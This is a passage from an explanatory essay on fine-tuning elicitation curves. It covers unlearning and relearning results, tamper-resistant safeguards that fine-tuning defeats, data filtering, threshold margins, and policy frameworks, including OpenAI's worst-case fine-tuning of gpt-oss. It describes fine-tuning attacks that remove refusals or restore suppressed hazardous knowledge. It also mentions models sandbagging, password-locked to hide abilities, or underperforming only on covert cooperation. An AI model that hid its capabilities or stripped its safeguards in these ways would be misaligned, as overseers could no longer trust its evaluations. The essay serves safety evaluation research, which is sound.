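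This supports the objection but doesn't show how much the objection matters for a large model, because the test models were several hundred times smaller than the main ones and their task was artificial. Some natural failures, such as answering in the wrong format, may even be easier to fix than a password lock, because the model was never trained to fail.

A single demonstration can unlock a locked model, but the experiments don't show how many demonstrations are enough for an ordinary model. They don't justify ending its curve at one demonstration, or at 16.

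### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Researchers test it by fine-tuning the treated model and checking whether the knowledge comes back. The elicitation curve from this test is called a relearning curve. It could be expected to rise as high as the original model's score.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the resulting models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons, and on which guessing scores 0.25. They then tried to recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts and with tampering, their term for changing the model's weights or internal activity.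 The fine-tuning runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

The table shows the original model and four of the unlearning methods. The last column measures how well each model holds a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
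| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

RR best balanced removing the target knowledge with preserving everything else. Prompts raised its score by only 0.02, but tampering recovered about nine-tenths of what unlearning had removed. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 0.25. Most of the rise in these relearning curves occurs at the first measured budget.

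In Che and colleagues' tests, TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, did so much better than the other methods. But the TAR model's conversation score shows that it had become barely fluent. A damaged model may fail a biology test because it can't answer questions properly, and it may be slow to learn anything. One way to check would be to fine-tune the same model on a harmless task. If that curve is also flat, the flat biology curve isn't good evidence that the model has lost its biology knowledge.

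Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting on 65 unlearned models, including several stages of each unlearning method. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the models, and at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A model's score after fine-tuning is therefore usually at least as high as the score a clever prompt could bring out.

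Recovery after fine-tuning on unrelated text is stronger evidence that a model kept its knowledge than quick recovery alone, because the model can't relearn answers from text that doesn't contain them. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all WMDP-Bio performance returned after 200 steps of fine-tuning, and that none of the tested unlearning methods, including its own, withstood such training. For earlier methods, even training on Wikipedia articles restored the original scores, so the knowledge must have still been in the model.

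In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), recovery depended more on whether the training text was structured like the forgotten text than on whether it covered the same topic. A relearning curve can therefore stay flat because the evaluator chose the wrong kind of text.

### Claims of durable safeguards

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. They usually state how much fine-tuning their safeguards can withstand. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) introduced TAR and claimed that adversaries couldn't remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The paper included tests of up to 5,000 steps. RepNoise's developers reported that a model protected by their method still refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to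 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of these tests with the developers' own models and code. For RepNoise, they only shuffled the training examples, which the original test had always presented in the same order. They ran each test five times, and the published result fell within the range they found. But at two of the training settings, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had no such safeguard.

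They reran three of the TAR tests in the same way, with 1,000 steps and five random seeds per test, and again found that changing the seed could be enough to defeat the safeguard. Small changes to the training program or the wording of the test prompt also led to very different results.

For a safeguard, the best result from several fine-tuning runs is therefore better to report than the average. If fine-tuning defeats a safeguard in one run out of five, the average may still make the safeguard look effective, but someone who tries five times has about a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

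TAR also shows that a safeguard can pass at one budget and fail at a larger one. When Che and colleagues tested nine fine-tuning attacks of at most 16 steps, only one raised the model's biology score by more than 0.10. Qi and colleagues defeated TAR with 1,000 steps. The two groups used different training settings, so the number of steps may not fully explain the difference, but testing only up to 16 steps would still have made TAR look much more robust than it is.

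Some recent claims still rest on small budgets. *DurableUn* (2026) reports that its method kept the score on forgotten material at zero after 50 steps of fine-tuning on 200 samples, while the scores for three other methods rose to between 0.11 and 0.44. But the run was short and the samples were unrelated to the forgotten material, so the result doesn't show whether the score would stay at zero after longer training or training on relevant text.

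Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims to conditions they have carefully tested, and compare this with the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. A claim about a fine-tuning safeguard could similarly specify how many training examples it can withstand, and with which training methods.

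### Knowledge the model never learned

Developers can also filter unwanted material out of the original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about potentially dangerous biology. The filters removed 5 to 10 percent of the training documents. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on general tests.

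Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, the biology test, so fine-tuning could raise a model's score by teaching it this trick. To correct for this, the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868 questions. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the full list of options.

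They then fine-tuned the models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, which was two passes over about 150 million distinct tokens, or 305 million tokens in total. They compared the filtered models with the unfiltered model and with versions of it that had circuit-breaking applied after training. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing safeguards applied after training.

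Filtering and circuit-breaking differed most clearly when the models were trained on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, while circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, as one would expect if filtering had kept the knowledge out of the model and circuit-breaking had only suppressed it. Training on unrelated text can restore suppressed knowledge, but it can't teach the model what it never learned.

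The result covers only small fine-tuning budgets. The largest run used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the 550 billion used in the original training, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A well-funded group could train for much longer, and the study doesn't show how well the filtered models would then perform. The unfiltered model also scored only about 50 percent on the public version of the test, so there wasn't much knowledge for the filtering to keep out.

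Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. A relearning curve measured without reference material would not show how well a model performs when given some.

### Comparing unlearned models with ignorant ones

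A filtered model is a good control for an unlearned one because it shows how long the same training takes when the knowledge is really missing. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using a small model (254 million parameters) trained on English Wikipedia. They removed its knowledge of biology in four ways, then fine-tuned each version on biology text until its loss matched that of a model trained on all the data.

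| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU, unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM, the paper's own method, reserves a small part of the network for biology during training and deletes it afterwards. The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of text, only about 15 percent as much as the model that had never read the biology articles, so most of what it had known must still have been there in some form. Without the filtered models for comparison, 13 million tokens might have looked like strong resistance to relearning.

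The wider filter added only 7 million tokens to the budget, so articles on medicine and chemistry apparently did little to help the model relearn biology, at least at this scale and when measured by loss.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar gap when the unwanted subject was medicine. Models trained on filtered data were about ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a model that had been made to unlearn medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared removing whole documents with removing only the relevant words and phrases.

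They also measured the effect of filtering in terms of the computing power used in the original training. Their largest model, trained without the medical words and phrases, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was only about one thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. But these comparisons measure how poorly a model predicts medical text before fine-tuning, and someone who wants to restore the knowledge wouldn't need to repeat the original training.

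*DETER* (2026) describes models whose developers both filtered out the target material and actively suppressed learning about it during the original training. At every model size, this more than doubled the fine-tuning needed to recover the ability, compared with either filtering alone or RMU.

Part of that gain may come from suppressing material that the filter missed. But if the filtered models already knew almost nothing about the subject, suppression must have worked mainly by making the subject harder to learn, rather than by removing knowledge. A model that relearns much faster than a filtered one has probably kept the knowledge. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because damage or training to resist relearning can also slow a model down.

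## How could a curve set a threshold for a dangerous capability?

Developers and regulators have to decide when a model is too dangerous to release or needs stronger protection. They could use an elicitation curve to define the threshold as a score δ and a training budget b. A model crosses the threshold if it scores at least δ with b or fewer fine-tuning examples. This is the earlier definition of having a capability, but someone now has to choose the numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a single pair for (b, δ)-adaptability, their version measured in bits. A regulator, however, can base the budget on an estimate of what a particular kind of attacker could collect, and the score on the level at which the model would help that attacker do harm.

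### Why one pair isn't enough

Suppose a hobbyist can collect 100 examples and has no skill, so a model that scores 0.50 would help them. A well-funded group can collect 1,000 examples, but its members are already skilled, so only a model that scores 0.70 would help them. The table applies both thresholds to the invented models, with straight lines between the measured points on a logarithmic axis.

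| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 within 100 examples | Crosses at about 46 examples | Doesn't cross (needs about 280) |
| 0.70 within 1,000 examples | Doesn't cross (still below 0.70 at 10,000) | Crosses at about 770 examples |

Each threshold catches one model and misses the other. A single pair could catch both, but it would also catch harmless models. Covering the hobbyist requires a budget of at least 100 examples and a score no higher than 0.50, while covering the group requires a budget of at least 1,000 examples and a score no higher than 0.70. The least strict pair that meets both requirements is a score of 0.50 within 1,000 examples. It would also catch a Model C that scores 0.30 after 100 examples and 0.60 after 1,000, even though that model is too weak to help either the hobbyist or the group.

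The alternative is to keep several pairs of budget and score, and act if a model crosses any of them. On the graph, the pairs form a stepped boundary. Here the dangerous score is 0.50 for budgets up to 100 examples and 0.70 from there to 1,000. A third pair could extend the boundary to a government with 10,000 examples. Evaluators don't have to rank two models whose curves cross, because they compare each model only with the boundary.

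Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes something like a two-step boundary, though without test scores or training budgets. The first threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second covers new kinds of weapon and assumes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. To meet it, a system must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. As in the invented example, the threshold for the stronger attacker requires a higher level of ability.

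### Why a low curve needs a margin

As explained earlier, a high score proves that the model can reach that level, but a low one may only reflect the evaluator's procedure. To rule out a threshold, the evaluator therefore needs a margin for attackers with a better procedure. Suppose an attacker's procedure might need k times fewer examples than the evaluator's, and might also score up to m higher. The evaluator can rule out the threshold only if

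f(k × b) + m < δ

Ye and Benton's tenfold saving suggests that k = 10 is a reasonable precaution. With m = 0.10 as well, both "doesn't cross" results in the table change to "crosses". For the hobbyist threshold, Model B scores 0.75 at 1,000 examples, far above 0.50 even before adding m. For the group's threshold, Model A scores 0.62 at 10,000 examples, and adding m gives 0.72, just over 0.70. The evaluator could clear A by reducing m to 0.05. To clear B with the same m, the evaluator would have to assume that attackers are at most about twice as efficient.

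The evaluator needs both margins because the score margin is weak where a curve is steep and the budget margin is weak where it is flat. Between 100 and 1,000 examples, where B's curve is steep, a score margin of 0.10 covers only an attacker who is 1.7 times as efficient. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, where A's curve is flat, a tenfold budget margin adds only 0.02 to the score. That budget margin would give almost no protection against an attacker whose better demonstrations raised the whole plateau, as better demonstrations did for the password-locked models.

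A score can also be above the threshold by chance. With four runs and 500 test questions, an interval of two standard errors around A's score of 0.55 includes its threshold of 0.50, and the interval around B's score of 0.75 includes its threshold of 0.70. If the averages stayed the same, seven runs and 1,000 questions would be enough to put both intervals just above their thresholds.

A test can therefore show that the model crosses the threshold, rule that out, or leave the question undecided, and a rule has to specify in advance what happens if the result is undecided. Treating "undecided" as "crossed" makes sense when the developer is about to publish the weights, because it can't take them back. A developer that keeps the weights can wait for more evidence, since it can still restrict the model later.

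According to the changelog of Anthropic's policy, an October 2024 update removed numerical specifics such as using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below a threshold. The update instead required evaluators to match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict what buffer was needed.

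Anthropic (2026) adds in its public log of policy updates that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, though the company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. In the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic tested whether a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold, without giving a distance.

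This history is a good reason to be wary of precise margins, and the values of k and m used here also rest on a handful of experiments. But outsiders can check and dispute a stated margin of ten, which they can't do with "sufficiently far".

### Bounding people and bounding the model

So far, b has been the budget of someone who wants to misuse the model. Some evaluations instead test what a model might do by itself, such as putting security holes into its developer's code. The Redwood Research post *when does capability elicitation bound risk* calls the two purposes human-bounding and generalization-bounding elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting or modifying it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might act in use, where something may bring out behaviour that didn't appear during testing.

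The two-part threshold suits human-bounding elicitation, in which a test team stands in for the attackers and needs at least as much labour and skill as they have. The post's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists they represent.

But attackers get better as researchers publish new training methods. A developer can deal with this by repeating the evaluation from time to time, as long as it keeps the weights secure and can respond to what it finds. Once the weights are public, retesting can't undo the release, so the original margin has to cover every later improvement. According to the post, a developer is unlikely to be able to assemble a team that could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

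In generalization-bounding elicitation there is no attacker, so b limits only the evaluator. A model that needs 1,000 demonstrations during testing may need none in use, perhaps because it was sandbagging or because the demonstrations suited it badly. According to the post, AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so training an agent to copy the humans could make it worse. The evaluator should therefore compare the highest score at any feasible budget with δ alone.

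This approach can overstate the danger, because a large budget may teach the model something it would never have done without the training. It can also understate the danger. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms only on secretly cooperating with other models, and that task is in the test half, training on the first five may never correct the underperformance, even with more examples.

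### Can enough data beat any test?

Training on a billion tokens of virology papers would probably raise almost any capable model's score on a virology test. If every model can pass with enough data, a threshold based on fine-tuning will eventually classify them all as dangerous, including the harmless ones.

The limit on b partly answers this objection. In Je and Raffel's study, for example, the Llama model was still well below human level on medical exam questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. But the objection still holds for an attacker with very large resources, because the budget would be high enough for most models to meet the threshold.

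A better way to set the threshold is to compare the model's curve with a control curve for a model that anyone can already download. The table adds a hypothetical model of this kind to the two discussed earlier.

| Fine-tuning examples | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Free model | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

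Model B reaches 0.70 within 1,000 examples, but so does the free model, and B is only 0.03 ahead at that budget. Releasing B would give the well-funded group very little it couldn't already get. Releasing A would make more difference to the hobbyist, who could reach 0.50 with 46 examples instead of about 150. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator trains the free model as carefully as the new one.

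If the rule lets each new release beat the best free model by up to 0.05, and each release then becomes the best free model, ten releases can raise the best available score by 0.50 without breaking the rule. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warn of this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

An evaluator can stop the drift by fixing the comparison at a date. In the threshold for new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed control gradually stops describing what attackers can get, so it is better for measuring total risk than for measuring the effect of one more release. An evaluator could plot both the fixed and the drifting control curves and state which decision each one is for.

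### What current rules and policies ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign up agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations, and the chapter lists fine-tuning as one technique. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. If their case for safety depends on safeguards, they must also stress-test those safeguards, for example with fine-tuning attacks.

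Matching the likely attackers means setting b according to the threat. The chapter's appendices on evaluation don't specify a budget or require scores at more than one. But signatories must define and justify their own risk tiers, so a company could write a two-part threshold into its framework.

The chapter also has a rule that resembles a control curve with a single point. It lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher than those of a model already accepted as safe. If the company ran these benchmarks without fine-tuning, Model B would pass because it scores 0.05 to 0.10 lower than Model A, even though B scores far higher than A after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. B might still fail another condition, that the company know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The European Commission's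 text also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" but doesn't give its size. Comparing the models at two or three fine-tuning budgets would make the rule much harder to pass by accident.

The chapter guards against many small increases adding up. An accepted model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the full risk assessment itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its thresholds in words. A model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study and asked for clear criteria for this classification. OpenAI replied that it weighs all the evidence together. It later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered before testing,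 but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them.

Ideally, METR would like developers to publish fixed thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, developers could share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation. Registering the threshold in advance matters even more with a curve, because a developer who saw the results first would have many combinations of budget and score to choose from and could pick one that its model doesn't reach.

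Anthropic's current policy says the company can't yet give details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Like the Code's appendices, the policy doesn't set a fine-tuning budget or require a curve.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

The study that METR reviewed is a detailed attempt to simulate an attacker with a stated budget. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computer systems. They assumed an attacker who has expertise in reinforcement learning, can collect relevant data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

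The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. The model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used OpenAI's o3 to insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

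The targeted training substantially raised the model's scores on many biology tests. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of 20 percent. On finding mistakes in protocols, the fine-tuned model stayed below the experts' 54 percent. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On external tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

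Fine-tuning made much less difference in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on held-out professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts added at most four percentage points.

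A two-part threshold leaves out another budget, the number of attempts at each task. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges with 367 tries at each. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

Most of the paper's results are scores from before and after training. It plots one partial elicitation curve, which shows biology scores against the number of reinforcement learning steps. The curve follows one training run, and there is no matching curve for another model. The paper also gives results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which is a useful intermediate point because it separates the model's refusals from its inability to do a task.

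The researchers report that most of the biology improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Refusals can be removed fairly cheaply, and "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars might get much of the same improvement. Scores at two or three smaller budgets would have shown how much of it each budget could achieve.

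One conclusion from these results is that the gpt-oss release added little to what people could already do with open models. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's contribution. The researchers didn't fine-tune the competing models, which probably made them look weaker. Training them the same way would have given the comparison a proper control curve. Even so, on most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss.

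OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also concludes that the model did not reach High capability even after this training. As with any low curve, the result may reflect weak elicitation rather than a limit of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and further training on biology texts might have helped.

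The fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had itself classified as below its High threshold, so there was some margin. But METR notes that o3 was close to the threshold and already scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. Without a published threshold, readers can't tell how wide the margin was.

The review had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved its post before publication, and METR could suggest only changes that were feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI said it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones and only partly met the request for clear criteria.

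METR also describes a risk outside the study's scope, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. Anyone, including the hobbyist, could download them and get the start-up's result with a budget of zero. For an open model, b should therefore reflect the largest budget of anyone who might publish retrained weights, which is a much higher limit than one attacker could afford.

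### Cost, dangerous data and closed models

Checking a few thresholds takes fewer training runs than drawing a full curve. With the two thresholds above and k = 10, the evaluator needs scores at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Four runs at each budget make 12 runs per model and task. Starting at the largest budget saves work. If the score there plus m is below 0.50, and the curve doesn't fall as the budget grows, four runs are enough to rule out both thresholds.

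The cost of a separate fine-tuning run for each budget is harder to justify when one run simulates an attacker with more than a million dollars. Scoring checkpoints from one large run would be cheaper but less accurate.

Dangerous training data is a more awkward problem. To test what an attacker could do with 1,000 examples of a weapons task, the evaluator has to collect those examples, and anyone who stole them would have the full training set. Wallace and colleagues reduced this risk by testing mostly on harmless tasks that require similar skills. They also kept the fine-tuned weights private and described their method only in outline. But a score on a harmless substitute may not match performance on the dangerous task. They note that even good scores in their hacking tests wouldn't prove High capability, although poor scores strongly suggest that the model lacks important skills.

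Publishing the result can also help attackers. If they read that 46 examples are enough, they know how much data to gather. A developer could instead publish only whether the model crossed each threshold and show the full curve to outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy similarly lets the company omit information that people could use to cause harm from the public version of its risk reports. When the company uses outside reviewers, they see a fuller version.

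For a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service, the relevant budget b depends on what access someone has. If the service doesn't offer fine-tuning, ordinary users have a budget of zero. If it does, b is whatever the service allows, and the evaluator should train under the same safeguards. If someone steals the weights, the whole curve matters. The same model could therefore be acceptable as a closed service and still need strong protection against theft.

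Outside evaluators can't measure that curve without the developer's help. The EU chapter calls for evaluation teams, including external ones, to have adequate access to the model, including its gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The teams should also have enough computing power for repeated runs, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.
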